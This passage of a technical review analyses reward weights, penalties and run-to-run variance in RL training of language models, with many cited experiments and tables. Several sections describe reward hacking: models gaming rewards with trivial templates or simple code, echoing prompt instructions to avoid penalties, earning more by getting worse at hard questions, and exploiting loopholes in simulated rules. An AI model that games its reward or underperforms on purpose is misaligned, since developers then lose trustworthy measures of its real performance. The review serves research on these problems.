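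A penalty above the break-even weight is evidently not enough to cause lasting collapse, because two models trained at w = 10 still answered most questions. The size of the excess may matter, since the penalty was about five times the break-even weight in the 1.5B experiment but 1.3 and 1.9 times in those two runs.

The studies also differ in when the model decides whether to answer or abstain. Che and colleagues made the model choose at the first token, before any reasoning. The puzzle model could reason for up to 4,096 tokens and abstain if it got stuck, which gave it much better information about whether its answer was right. None of these studies varied when the model decided while keeping the penalty fixed, so this explanation remains untested.

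### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question, and a second output reports a confidence c that the answer is right. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)².

The expected reward changes with the reported confidence c at a rate of 2(q − c), where q is the probability that the answer is correct, so the best report is c = q. This gradient has no factor that shrinks as a choice becomes certain. After training, the developer shows an answer only if c exceeds w/(1 + w), where w is the penalty for a wrong answer, and can therefore change w without retraining the model.

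The choice of the new weight α still matters. With α = 0, a model that is right with probability q and reports its confidence accurately receives an average reward of 1 − q + q², which is 0.76 when it is right 40% of the time and 0.91 when it is right 10% of the time. It could therefore increase its reward by getting worse at hard questions. Any α above 1 removes this incentive, and Che and colleagues used 2.

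In the simulation with the clearest signal, this method achieved 97% of the best possible score at w = 4.5, where the penalty had produced total refusal. In three runs of the 1.5B language model, coverage at the 82% threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the confidence reports, fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single 7B run reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

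The Brier scores are less impressive than they look. If they cover the same questions as the accuracy figures, the smaller model would score about 0.21 and the larger one about 0.05 by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. The confidence estimates may therefore do little to separate questions the model knows from those it doesn't. Che and colleagues also used a small added component to read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they did not test whether the model can state its confidence in words.

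On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models trained at each penalty w with a model trained with RLCR, a related method that uses stated confidence. The two approaches scored almost the same at w = 0. At w = 10, the RLCR model answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 2.6% wrongly, while the model trained with the penalty answered 62.9% correctly and 2.8% wrongly.

Part of that gap came from the threshold. Lowering it from 91% to 83% would have given 80.9% correct and 5.8% wrong answers, raising the score at w = 10 from 0.167 to 0.229. The model trained with the penalty scored 0.354, so most of the gap would remain. Coverage changed by 0.1 percentage points between thresholds of 67% and 83%, then fell by 41 points between 83% and 91%, because many of the stated confidences lay between those two values. Behaviour can therefore change sharply with w under this method, but a developer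 can find the thresholds where this happens and adjust the threshold without retraining the model.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model for several penalties by drawing w at random and stating it in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the stated penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. The model behaved much like one trained at a fixed w of 3.6, the average of the values in the prompts.

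## Experiments on structured outputs

When a model writes JSON, database queries or tool calls (instructions that other software executes), its output may not parse, or it may parse but have the wrong content. Developers therefore often reward both valid form and correct content. A simple output that passes the checks is then the safe choice, much as "I don't know" is when wrong answers are penalized.

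### Reward weights for process diagrams

The most detailed experiment on such rewards is in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions of business processes into JSON objects, which software then converts into diagrams in a standard notation called BPMN. An output is valid if it parses, converts to BPMN and contains at least two flow objects, such as tasks or events. Each valid output gets three scores between 0 and 1:

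- Syntactic quality is the average result on 16 BPMN rules, such as giving every split in the process a matching join.
- Pragmatic quality averages 15 measures of how easy the diagram is to understand, which tend to favour small and simple diagrams.
- Semantic quality averages seven measures of similarity to a reference diagram.

The reward for a valid output is a weighted average of the three scores. An invalid output gets −1, or 0 in the setting without a penalty. The training algorithm, GSPO, normalises rewards within each group, as GRPO does. Each group had four outputs, and training was a single pass through 1,552 examples.

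Rombach and colleagues used six reward settings, including a duplicate of the equal-weight reward as a rough check on run-to-run variation. Training started from either the original model or one that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on example diagrams. They tested every model with and without a grammar that restricts its output, which makes 48 configurations. Because the grammar applies only at test time, these configurations come from 24 trained models.

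The table gives results on 105 test descriptions for the models that started from supervised fine-tuning, without the grammar. Weights and scores are in the order syntactic, pragmatic, semantic.

| Reward | Weights | Invalid output earns | Llama scores | Llama valid | Qwen scores | Qwen valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | – | 0.824 / 0.794 / 0.561 | 36 | 0.869 / 0.807 / 0.595 | 78 |
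| Equal | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | −1 | 0.926 / 0.934 / 0.594 | 102 | 0.888 / 0.923 / 0.567 | 101 |
| Equal, no penalty | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0.917 / 0.931 / 0.594 | 99 | 0.750 / 0.964 / 0.547 | 104 |
| Syntactic-heavy | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | −1 | 0.662 / 0.884 / 0.551 | 82 | 0.881 / 0.930 / 0.585 | 99 |
| Pragmatic-heavy | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | −1 | 0.871 / 0.813 / 0.593 | 82 | 0.812 / 0.946 / 0.592 | 102 |
| Semantic-heavy | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | −1 | 0.801 / 0.822 / 0.564 | 38 | 0.816 / 0.962 / 0.548 | 92 |

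The quality scores are averages over valid outputs only. The mediocre scores of Llama's semantic-heavy model cover 38 outputs and exclude 67 failures. A model's average is also inflated if it mostly succeeds on easy descriptions. The paper's significance tests compare two models only on descriptions for which both gave a valid output, which controls for difficulty but still ignores the failures.

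### A template without the penalty

When invalid outputs earned 0 instead of −1, Llama hardly changed, but Qwen converged on a template that was almost the same for every description. Its syntactic scores averaged 0.750 with a standard deviation of only 0.002. The template satisfied about 12 of the 16 rules and scored very well on pragmatic quality because it was so small.

After supervised fine-tuning, only 36 of Llama's 105 outputs were valid, compared with 78 of Qwen's. These figures, from Rombach and colleagues' own table, contradict their explanation of Llama's result, which is that supervised fine-tuning had already made its outputs reliably valid and left nothing for the penalty to correct.

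The template was valid for 104 of the 105 descriptions, three more than the varied outputs of the model trained with the penalty, so a single structure was evidently enough for validity. This counts against their suggestion that, for Qwen, the penalty preserved variety because different processes need different structures to be valid.

A simpler explanation for Llama is group normalisation. Suppose a group has three valid outputs with rewards of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76, and one invalid output. The invalid output's advantage is −1.73 whether its reward is −1 or 0, so removing the penalty barely weakens the push towards validity. Removing it does make quality count for more, because the gap in advantage between the best and worst valid outputs rises from 0.05 to 0.12. This may have strengthened the early push towards simple diagrams, but the same would apply to Llama. Qwen's template could also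 be partly due to chance, since each distinct set-up had only one training run.

### Emphasising one dimension

For the models in the table, giving one dimension three times the weight of each of the others raised its score in one of six cases, Qwen's pragmatic quality. Llama's syntactic score fell from 0.926 to 0.662 under the reward that emphasised syntax. Rombach and colleagues propose two reasons. If the outputs in a group barely differ on the dominant dimension, their ranking becomes noisy. And because all three scores depend on the same diagram, trying to improve one can damage structure that the others depend on. The researchers recommend equal weights as the default.

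The runs that skipped supervised fine-tuning support this recommendation much less. In those runs, giving a dimension more weight raised its score in five of six cases relative to the equal-weight run, but in only three relative to the duplicate run. Llama's semantic-heavy run produced 93 valid outputs, compared with 88 under equal weights, so a heavy semantic weight does not always stop Llama from learning to write valid diagrams.

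Llama's equal-weight run from the original model ended with scores of 0.664, 0.885 and 0.546, almost the same as those of the syntactic-heavy run in the table. The two runs may well have converged on the same template, even though only one of them had a reward that emphasised syntax.

### Scoring policies under one another's rewards

The consistency test described earlier can show whether a disappointing result comes from the reward itself or from a failure to optimise it. Each policy should score at least as well under its own reward as any other policy does. A score that includes invalid outputs is the average reward of the valid outputs times their share of all outputs, plus the reward for an invalid output times the share of invalid ones.

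Take Llama and the semantic-heavy reward. The valid outputs of the equal-weight policy earn 0.2 × 0.926 + 0.2 × 0.934 + 0.6 × 0.594 = 0.728 on average. With 102 valid outputs and three invalid ones, the policy scores

0.728 × 102/105 − 3/105 = 0.679.

The policy trained on the semantic-heavy reward averages 0.663 on its 38 valid outputs and scores −0.398 overall. The table shows the same calculation for the other rewards.

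| Reward used for scoring | Llama, equal-weight policy | Llama, policy trained on this reward | Qwen, equal-weight policy | Qwen, policy trained on this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, no penalty | 0.795 | 0.767 | 0.762 | 0.746 |
| Syntactic-heavy | 0.808 | 0.315 | 0.761 | 0.727 |
| Pragmatic-heavy | 0.811 | 0.391 | 0.775 | 0.796 |
| Semantic-heavy | 0.679 | −0.398 | 0.638 | 0.476 |

All three of Llama's runs with unequal weights failed the test by wide margins. The semantic-heavy run barely improved its own reward from the −0.431 that the model would have scored before reinforcement learning. Training with different weights found a much better policy for that same reward. The scores come from test descriptions rather than the training set, but sampling error could hardly produce a gap of more than one point. A KL penalty is also an unlikely explanation, because the training objective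 printed in the paper has none.

The semantic weight probably did not cause this failure directly. When training began, valid outputs received on average 1.66 more reward than invalid ones under the semantic-heavy weighting and 1.73 more under equal weights, so after normalisation the push towards validity would have been almost the same. The model also had plenty of opportunity to learn validity, because about 80% of groups of four would contain both valid and invalid outputs if a third of outputs were valid and all descriptions were equally hard. An unlucky or unstable run is therefore a plausible explanation, which repeat runs could test.

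Qwen's results are less clear. Under its own reward, the pragmatic-heavy policy scored higher than the equal-weight policy but slightly lower than the template policy (0.796 against 0.820). That gap is too small to show that the run failed. The semantic-heavy policy failed more clearly, scoring 0.16 less than the equal-weight policy, mostly because it produced nine more invalid outputs.

Under the reward without a penalty, the template policy scored 0.016 below the equal-weight policy, a gap equivalent to about two invalid outputs. With the penalty restored, the template policy scored higher, at 0.737 against 0.724. Each policy thus slightly outscored the other under the reward that the other was trained on. These gaps are too small to establish that either run failed. They suggest that both rewards score varied diagrams and one repeated template almost equally, so a developer who prefers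 one would have to reward it explicitly.

### Removing a term and varying its weight

Many papers on structured output remove reward terms entirely without trying intermediate weights. Hu and Wu did this for their recipe-writing model, whose reward puts more weight on valid structure than on content. They report averages over three runs.

| Term removed | Valid JSON | Structural accuracy | Content accuracy |
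|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Parseable JSON | 68.3% | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| Required keys | 90.5% | 45.6% | 85.0% |
| Conventional formatting | 88.2% | 87.1% | 84.2% |

Removing the reward for parseable JSON or for required keys mainly damaged the behaviour that reward targeted. Content accuracy stayed within two points throughout, although Hu and Wu did not remove the content reward.

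They cite this table as evidence that the system is robust to moderate changes in the weight on parseable JSON. The table includes only weights of 1.0 and 0, so it can't show the effect of moderate changes, and setting the weight to 0 lowered validity by 23.8 percentage points. They also say the weights made the model learn syntax before content. Without runs at other weights, it is equally possible that the model learned syntax first because it is easier.

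*EXPO-SQL* (2026) shows that a reward term can matter a good deal even if its exact weight matters little, so experiments that change a weight need to be separated from those that remove a term. It trained models to translate questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries, and rewarded clauses that contain an error differently from those that do not. Changing the size of this difference while keeping the order of the rewards left scores between 70.8 and 71.3. Removing the difference lowered the score to 68.5.

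The effect of removing a format reward also varies widely between tasks. *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL* (2026), another study of database queries, reports a drop of 3.39% without its format reward and 3.78% without its reward for grammatical queries. *Agent World Model* (2026) trained agents to make tool calls over many steps. Without a format reward, more than 20% of the calls were still malformed after 50 training steps, and task completion levelled off below 40%. Format errors probably do more harm in this setting because one malformed call can disrupt later steps in the task.

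Removing an efficiency penalty can lower scores just as much. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) rewards a model for making the tool calls in a reference solution. On its own, this reward encourages unnecessary calls, since each extra call is another chance to match the reference. Removing the penalty for excess calls lowered scores by about nine points across three benchmarks, as did removing a bonus for choosing the right tools.

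Adding a reward term can also make outputs better formed but less accurate. *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to write queries in SPARQL, a language for searching linked data. Adding a reward for resembling a reference query raised the share of executable queries from 0.83 to 0.85 but lowered the F1 score, a measure of answer correctness, from 0.48 to 0.45. These differences are small, but their directions are consistent with the model copying the form of the reference without its meaning.

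### Sweeps that varied the weights

*Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) varied the weight on format while training a model to write code that solves optimisation problems. The weights on format and on a correct answer always added up to 1. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave 34.1% accuracy, and reinforcement learning with no format reward raised this to 41.7%. A small format weight worked best, because it gave the model some reward for usable code before the model could solve many problems.

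At a format weight of 0.5, accuracy was 48.5%, lower than at the best setting. The paper attributes the loss to reward hacking, in which the model earned the easier reward by writing simple code that ran. This resembles the drift towards trivial valid outputs in the invoice example, but accuracy did not collapse and was still 6.8 points higher than with no format reward.

*AdaReasoner* (2026) found much greater sensitivity to reward weights in a model that uses tools to reason about images. The model was trained for 100 steps at each of four ratios between the tool-use and accuracy weights. The results below are for VSP, a planning benchmark with separate navigation and verification tasks.

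| Tool weight : accuracy weight | Navigation | Verification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | 51.8% | 95.0% | 71.5% |
| 1 : 2 | 49.5% | 95.8% | 70.6% |
| 1 : 1 | 64.0% | 96.4% | 78.7% |
| 2 : 1 | 90.3% | 96.8% | 93.3% |

Navigation improved by 26 points between the last two ratios, while verification had little room to improve. A developer who evaluated only verification, or who compared navigation at only the first two ratios, would have concluded that the weights hardly mattered.

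The highest ratio tested gave the best results, so the sweep does not show where a larger tool reward would start to hurt them. *ReEx-SQL* (2025) has the same limitation for database queries. Raising the weight on database exploration improved results, as did raising the weights on format and successful execution, and the setting that raised all three scored highest.

The range of useful weights can also be narrow. *Synthesize and Reward* gives a small extra reward for passing the right values to a tool. A weight of 0.1 improved results on three benchmarks, but much higher and much lower weights did not bring similar gains.

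Some developers adjust the weights while watching training. In *MENTOR* (2025), which also trained a model to use tools, the developers changed the weights when one term dominated the others or when invalid calls suddenly became more common. They settled on 0.7 for correctness, 0.3 for following a teacher model's strategy and 0.1 for valid tool calls, then varied each weight separately around those values. Because they had already selected this range for stable training, testing only within it may make the method look less sensitive than it was during tuning.

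### When penalties add up

The text generator mentioned earlier, which fell back on echoing simple text under its combined penalties, comes from *RLNVR* by Krishnan and Evans. The 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote social media posts, and its positive rewards were typically between 0.1 and 0.8. The penalties were 0.2 to 0.3 for echoing the prompt, 0.1 for posts that resembled one another, 0.15 to 0.2 for repetition, 0.2 for certain other patterns and 0.2 for an empty response. The text it echoed included the instructions in its prompt, and Krishnan and Evans conclude that it had learned to avoid penalties instead of seeking reward.

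The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because it comes from a case report about free text, with no controlled comparison between penalty levels. The developers also rewrote the prompt to stop the echoing, so the smaller penalties may not account for all of the improvement. An earlier run, before the developers added the penalties for similarity and repetition, had collapsed into identical posts with only a title and a link.

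The penalty totals are also inconsistent. Krishnan and Evans first give the original maximum penalty as 0.85, then say they reduced it from 2.8 to 0.85. The penalties they list add up to between 0.85 and 1.0. These may be the reduced values, since a cut from 2.8 to 0.85 is 70%, within the 60 to 75% they report. If so, the combined penalties in the final setting exceed the limit they set, which is half of a typical positive reward.

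*SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write formal specifications, which state what a program must do so that software can verify it. A specification that requires nothing always passes verification, so it could outscore a serious attempt that fails. *SpecRL* prevents this by giving empty specifications a reward of zero, which avoids adding another penalty whose weight would need tuning.

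## Experiments that found little sensitivity

Several research teams have found that changing their reward weights had little effect on their models' performance. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which trained a model to write case reports on rare diseases, compared four sets of weights on six reward terms, starting each run from the same checkpoint. Average scores ranged only from 70.65 to 71.68. *MIC* (2026), which trained a model to explain why an image does not match a claim, compared three sets of weights and found none that was consistently best. Its conclusion is appropriately limited to "moderate changes" in the weights.

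Such results are evidence that reward weights do not always need careful tuning. But a sweep can look flat for several reasons. The model's behavior may really be stable over a wide range of weights, or the tested weights may all lie on one side of the interval where behavior changes. Training may have stopped before the runs diverged, or the main metric may not capture what changed. The model may also incur the penalty so rarely that changing its weight has little effect on the average reward.

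### Two penalties on spatial reasoning

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *ProSR* to test some of these explanations. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer questions about spatial relations in images. When they rewarded only correct and well-formatted answers, GRPO made the model more likely to give the same answer when they replaced the image with a blank one. It also made the model's uncertainty more likely to rise again late in its reasoning.

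They added a penalty for each. The blank-image penalty applies if the model gives the same answer with and without the image and its uncertainty follows a similar course both times. The late-rise penalty applies if uncertainty in the last part of the reasoning exceeds uncertainty in the middle by more than a set margin. Both weights were 0.1 by default, and the sweep changed one weight at a time to 0.05 or 0.2. The table also includes the results of removing each penalty, from a separate experiment in the same paper. The average score covers five benchmarks.

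| Weight | Blank-image penalty varied: average score | Same answer with a blank image | Late-rise penalty varied: average score | Large late rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.4 | 52.3% | 67.1 | 10.84% |
| 0.05 | 68.5 | 35.6% | 68.8 | 1.86% |
| 0.1 | 69.3 | 33.8% | 69.3 | 0.17% |
| 0.2 | 69.0 | 34.5% | 69.1 | 0.49% |

Over the fourfold range from 0.05 to 0.2, the average score stayed between 68.5 and 69.3. The rate of large late rises changed by a factor of eleven, but the absolute change was small, equivalent to the difference between about nine of the 480 diagnostic questions and one. A developer who cared only about accuracy could reasonably say that the results barely changed across the sweep, but the change would matter to one who needed late rises to be very rare.

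The top row shows that most of the effect occurs below the lowest weight in the sweep. For each penalty, raising the weight from 0 to 0.05 produced about three quarters of the total gain in average score between 0 and 0.1. It also produced 84% of the fall in late rises and 90% of the fall in repeated answers. The sweep therefore covers only the upper end of the range of weights over which the results change. Because of group normalisation, much of the change may occur at weights very close to zero, as with length penalties in groups where every answer is wrong.

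The penalties also had little left to reduce at the default weights. Large late rises had almost disappeared, so doubling the weight of the penalty on them could not remove many more. The blank-image penalty applies only when the similarity between the two courses of uncertainty exceeds 0.4. The average similarity was 0.45 with neither penalty and 0.29 with both, so probably few outputs still received a large penalty.

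Raising either penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.2 made the behaviour that penalty targets slightly more common, which should not happen if training finds the best policy. The increases amount to fewer than four of the 480 questions and are probably noise. Li and colleagues report no repeat runs for the sweep, and one pass through the training data took about 1,300 GPU-hours. Their results support any weight from 0.05 to 0.2 for one penalty if the other stays at 0.1. Removing both penalties lowered the average score to 64.0, so the results do not show that the penalties are unimportant.

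### A search agent with two coefficients

Varying one weight at a time can miss a sensitive region altogether. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for information. During training, the model reviews its search after answering. If it judges the search incomplete, it continues searching and answers again. With n reviews, the reward is

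R = (answer reward) · dⁿ⁻¹ + w · (assessment reward).

The decay factor d is between 0 and 1, so it reduces the reward for a correct answer that took repeated reviews. The assessment reward is 1 if the answer is correct after a review, −0.1 if a wrong answer stays wrong, and −2 if the review makes a correct answer wrong. The table gives each run's highest and final validation scores.

| w | d | Final score | Best score | Fall from best |
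|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 42.6 | 55.5 | 12.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 52.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 0 |

With w fixed at 0.5, changing d moved the final score by less than four points. Lowering w to 0.2 had a much larger effect. The score reached 55.5 and then fell to 42.6, a drop far larger than the sampling error expected with about 1,500 validation questions.

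The researchers ran five of the nine combinations of w and d, and tested all three values of d only at w = 0.5, where training was stable. The results don't show how d affects training at w = 0.2, where a stricter decay might have steadied the run or made it worse. The finding that performance is robust to d therefore applies only to w = 0.5.

The best scores alone would have been misleading about w. The run at w = 0.2 has the second-highest best score of the five runs, but its final score is the lowest by nine points. Judging by best scores also makes the results look more sensitive to d than to w. Keeping the best checkpoint is a sensible way to choose a model for use, and Lee, Song and colleagues did so for their main results, but in a sensitivity study it discards the evidence of collapse.

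They attribute the collapse to the low weight on the assessment reward. This is plausible, but they report no repeat runs for the sweep, and other runs in the paper declined for different reasons. A Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO, for example, fell from 52.3 to 44.4. If too little weight causes collapse, removing the assessment reward should be at least as harmful as setting w to 0.2. Yet they describe a run with the decay but no assessment reward as substantially more stable than a run with neither. They give no final score for that run, so it is hard to tell whether w = 0.2 tends to cause collapse or whether the one run at that setting went badly by chance.

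The response to d may also be flat because d rarely affects the reward. The decay reduces the reward only for correct answers that took at least two reviews, and these may be uncommon. A wrong final answer earns no answer reward, and a correct answer after one review keeps its full reward. Counting the reviews at each setting would distinguish this explanation from a real plateau.

Testing the weights jointly gives better evidence than varying them one at a time. *AirNav* (2026) trained a model to navigate drones, with one reward for distance from the next subgoal and another for heading. It tried all nine combinations of 0.5, 1 and 2 for the two weights, including those that a one-at-a-time sweep leaves out, such as one weight being four times the other. The success rate varied by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

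The nine combinations are less varied than they appear, though, because they include only five distinct ratios between the two weights. Doubling both weights leaves their ratio unchanged, and group normalisation largely cancels the change in scale. As in *ProSR*, the terms themselves mattered. In a separate experiment, they contributed more to performance than any other part of the reward.

### Penalties from zero to twenty times the default

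Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found little sensitivity to the size of penalties, even across a wide range, in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They rebuilt 32 sets of real rules as simulations, leaving out the amendments that later closed known loopholes. A 30-billion-parameter model proposed strategies, and a second model simulated the consequences and awarded points. In a social media simulation, for instance, a strategy gained a point for every thousand views, but lost 10 points if the platform removed its content and 100 if the platform suspended the account. The researchers multiplied all such deductions by 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 or 20 and left the gains unchanged.

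Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on recall, the share of the known loopholes that the model found at some point during a run. Recall was 61% at the default penalty, and the model still found most of the loopholes at 20 times that penalty.

The likely reason is that the penalties apply to bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, and not to the use of a loophole. A strategy that follows the letter of the rules may avoid those outcomes and so earn the same score at every multiplier. Raising the multiplier would then discourage open violations without reducing the gains from the loophole.

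The training method also limited the multiplier's effect. It ranked the scores within each group of six strategies and based the reward on the ranks, with a bonus for beating the best score so far. Suppose one strategy gains 300 points and loses 10 points times the multiplier for removed content, while another gains 250 with no deduction. The first ranks higher until the multiplier reaches 5, then the second does. Raising the multiplier from 6 to 20 does not change their order. If both strategies use loopholes, training favours a loophole at any multiplier.

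Recall is a lenient measure, however, because it counts a loophole as found if even one of the 60 strategies sampled during a run exploits it. Sampling 60 strategies from the model without training it already gave a recall of 54%, so training at the default penalty added only about seven points. A large drop would have required a penalty to push recall below that starting level, and each run lasted only ten iterations. The sweep is good evidence that these deductions do not prevent the model from discovering loopholes, but weaker evidence about how often a fully trained model would use them.

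### Effects on timing

Penalties that delay a behaviour can look ineffective if the only measure is whether it ever occurs. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in training that combines a main reward with a secondary one. The reward weights affected when the secondary reward took over, but not the final result of training.

If that pattern is common, a sweep's result depends heavily on when it ends. The weights will seem to make little difference if all the runs stop before the takeover, when they look equally good, or continue long after it, when they look equally bad. The length-penalty sweep that looked flat at step 400 was an example of stopping too early. *MedCaseAgent* gave every set of weights the same training budget, which makes the comparison fair but does not show that the budget was large enough for the runs to diverge.

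### Measures that miss the change

*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to describe emotions in its own words. The reward rose when the model's words matched the reference and did not fall when it added synonyms, so the model learned to write long, repetitive lists. The researchers tried three penalties of increasing strength. Performance was 68.39 without a penalty and 68.05, 67.79 and 67.60 with the three penalties, a range of less than one point.

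The penalty hardly affected that score, but all three penalties stopped the overlong outputs, and the strictest one caused the reward to deteriorate during training. The score could not show the first effect because it had encouraged the overlong outputs by giving credit for extra words without penalising redundancy. Similarly, in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, accuracy levelled off as the length penalty weakened, while responses kept growing.

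### How far a plateau extends

*STAPO* (2026) provides the most convincing evidence of a plateau because its sweep includes weights high enough to eliminate the benefit. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, and raised the weights on an extra reward and an extra penalty together. The baseline scored 83.1. The score peaked at 86.7 with both weights at 0.005, declined slightly at 0.01 and 0.02 while staying above the baseline, and fell to 82.7, just below the baseline, at 0.04.

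In *STAPO*, at least some of the benefit remained when the weights varied fourfold, but not when they varied eightfold. *ProSR* and *AirNav* each tested a fourfold range, so their scores could also drop just outside it. *STAPO* would have looked just as safe if its sweep had ended at 0.02. The drop also shows that harm from these weights can lower the score, which a completely flat sweep leaves in doubt.

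A plateau found with one model or training algorithm may not apply to another. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, unequal weights shifted Qwen's quality scores less than Llama's. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) trained models to make tool calls in multilingual settings and tripled the weight on a reward for individual tokens. The accuracy of the language used in the calls rose from 74.0 to 77.7 under GRPO, but fell from 72.6 to 50.8 under PPO, an older algorithm that here normalised advantages over the whole batch.

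## Differences between runs with the same weights

Most of the sweeps described so far trained one model at each reward weight, so any two of their models differ in chance events during training as well as in reward weight. Lee and colleagues' length-penalty sweep gives an idea of how much chance can affect the results. The three runs with a penalty on wrong answers finished at an average accuracy of 64.6%, while the two unpenalised runs finished at 84.4% and 59.6%. The penalty therefore appears to lower accuracy by 20 points or raise it by five, depending on which unpenalised run is used for comparison.

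When two runs use different reward weights, the difference between their results is the effect of the weight plus the difference between two chance deviations. If the standard deviation between runs with the same weight is σ, the chance part has a standard deviation of σ√2. One run per weight gives only the total, not the two parts separately. A sweep over many weights gives some information about chance, because random deviations rarely fall along a smooth curve. But using that information requires assuming that the true response is smooth, which is often what the sweep was meant to test.

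### An exact test of the length-penalty sweep

In that sweep, all three runs with a positive weight collapsed, as did one of the two with a weight of zero. If the weight had no effect on collapse, the surviving run was equally likely to be any of the five, so the chance that it had a weight of zero was 2/5. Fisher's exact test therefore gives p = 0.4, which is no evidence of an effect.

Five runs split this way could not have given a convincing answer. Even if both runs at zero had survived and the other three had collapsed, p would have been 0.1. With equal numbers of runs at two weights, a perfect separation gives p below 0.05 in a two-sided test only if there are at least four runs at each weight.

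The collapse rates cannot be estimated precisely from so few runs. At 95% confidence, one collapse in two runs is compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 99%, and three collapses in three runs with any rate above 37%. The penalty could therefore either make collapse much more likely or make no difference.

Lee and colleagues' comparison of different kinds of reward is stronger evidence. Using the corrected count given earlier, collapse occurred in all seven cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers and in two of the seven without one (p = 0.02). The test treats the cases as otherwise interchangeable, although they also differ in how they reward correct answers. The comparison is also only between rewards with and without the term, so it doesn't show how the risk of collapse depends on the term's weight.

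### Runs, answers and questions

Three kinds of chance affect a benchmark score:

- Two training runs with identical settings produce different models.
- One model, sampled twice on the same question, can answer correctly once and wrongly the next time.
- A different set of test questions would have been slightly easier or harder.

Variation between runs, randomness in sampled answers and differences in question difficulty each need a different remedy. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, average accuracy is 60%, and a developer tests one trained model on 500 questions, sampling one answer to each. Suppose also that sampled answers and differences in difficulty contribute equally to the remaining error. The table shows the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true average for that reward weight.

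| What the developer multiplies by ten | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6 points |
| Answers per question | 4.3 points |
| Test questions | 4.1 points |
| Training runs | 2.1 points |

Using more questions and collecting more answers improves the measurement of one trained model, but it doesn't show how another model trained with the same recipe would perform. When two models answer the same questions, some of the error from question difficulty cancels out of the comparison, but the variation between training runs remains.

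Small test sets can also make scores imprecise. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives a 95% margin of error of about ±16 points for a test of 36 questions and ±4.4 points for one of 500. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The largest spread in accuracy among the replicated studies here comes from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers and has no reward to weight. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They compared several datasets and recipes, running most of them once, and then retrained one configuration with new seeds. The seed changed only the order of the data and the starting values of the small set of parameters being trained.

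The three runs with the same reward weights scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The test questions were the same each time, and the model always chose its most probable next token, so neither the questions nor sampling can explain the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the error from the choice of test questions at ±3.4 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the comparable margin for variation between runs is about ±8.6 points.

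The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. The one accuracy effect they still trust, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training, is also smaller than the range, but it is based on 15 separately trained models, so much of the chance variation averages out.

Two runs scored near 76 and one near 69, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. The low run scored 35.6% on logic questions, compared with 54% to 56% in the others, and omitted the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 3% and 10%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three fails this way, but one failure in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

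They also describe the length of the model's reasoning as stable across seeds, at 132, 148 and 152 words. But relative to its average, length varied about as much as accuracy (7% against 6%). Length is the more useful measure because fine-tuning cut it from about 1,010 words to about 150, while accuracy barely changed.

### Reinforcement learning

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to write programs for competitions. The reward was 1 if a program passed the tests and 0 otherwise. They varied the strictness of the tests by including or leaving out large inputs, on which slow programs fail. They repeated three of these settings with three seeds each, at two model sizes.

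In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained three-billion-parameter models to answer questions by searching. They ran two reinforcement-learning methods and one method based on supervised fine-tuning with five seeds each. The table lists the two kinds of training separately.

| Study | Runs per setting | Measure | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervised fine-tuning** | | | |
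| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 3 | Accuracy in Greek | 4.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | 5 | Average of seven search benchmarks | 0.7 |
| **Reinforcement learning** | | | |
| Ma and colleagues, both methods | 5 | Average of seven search benchmarks | 0.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 32B model | 3 | Programs correct at the first attempt | 0.2 to 0.5 |
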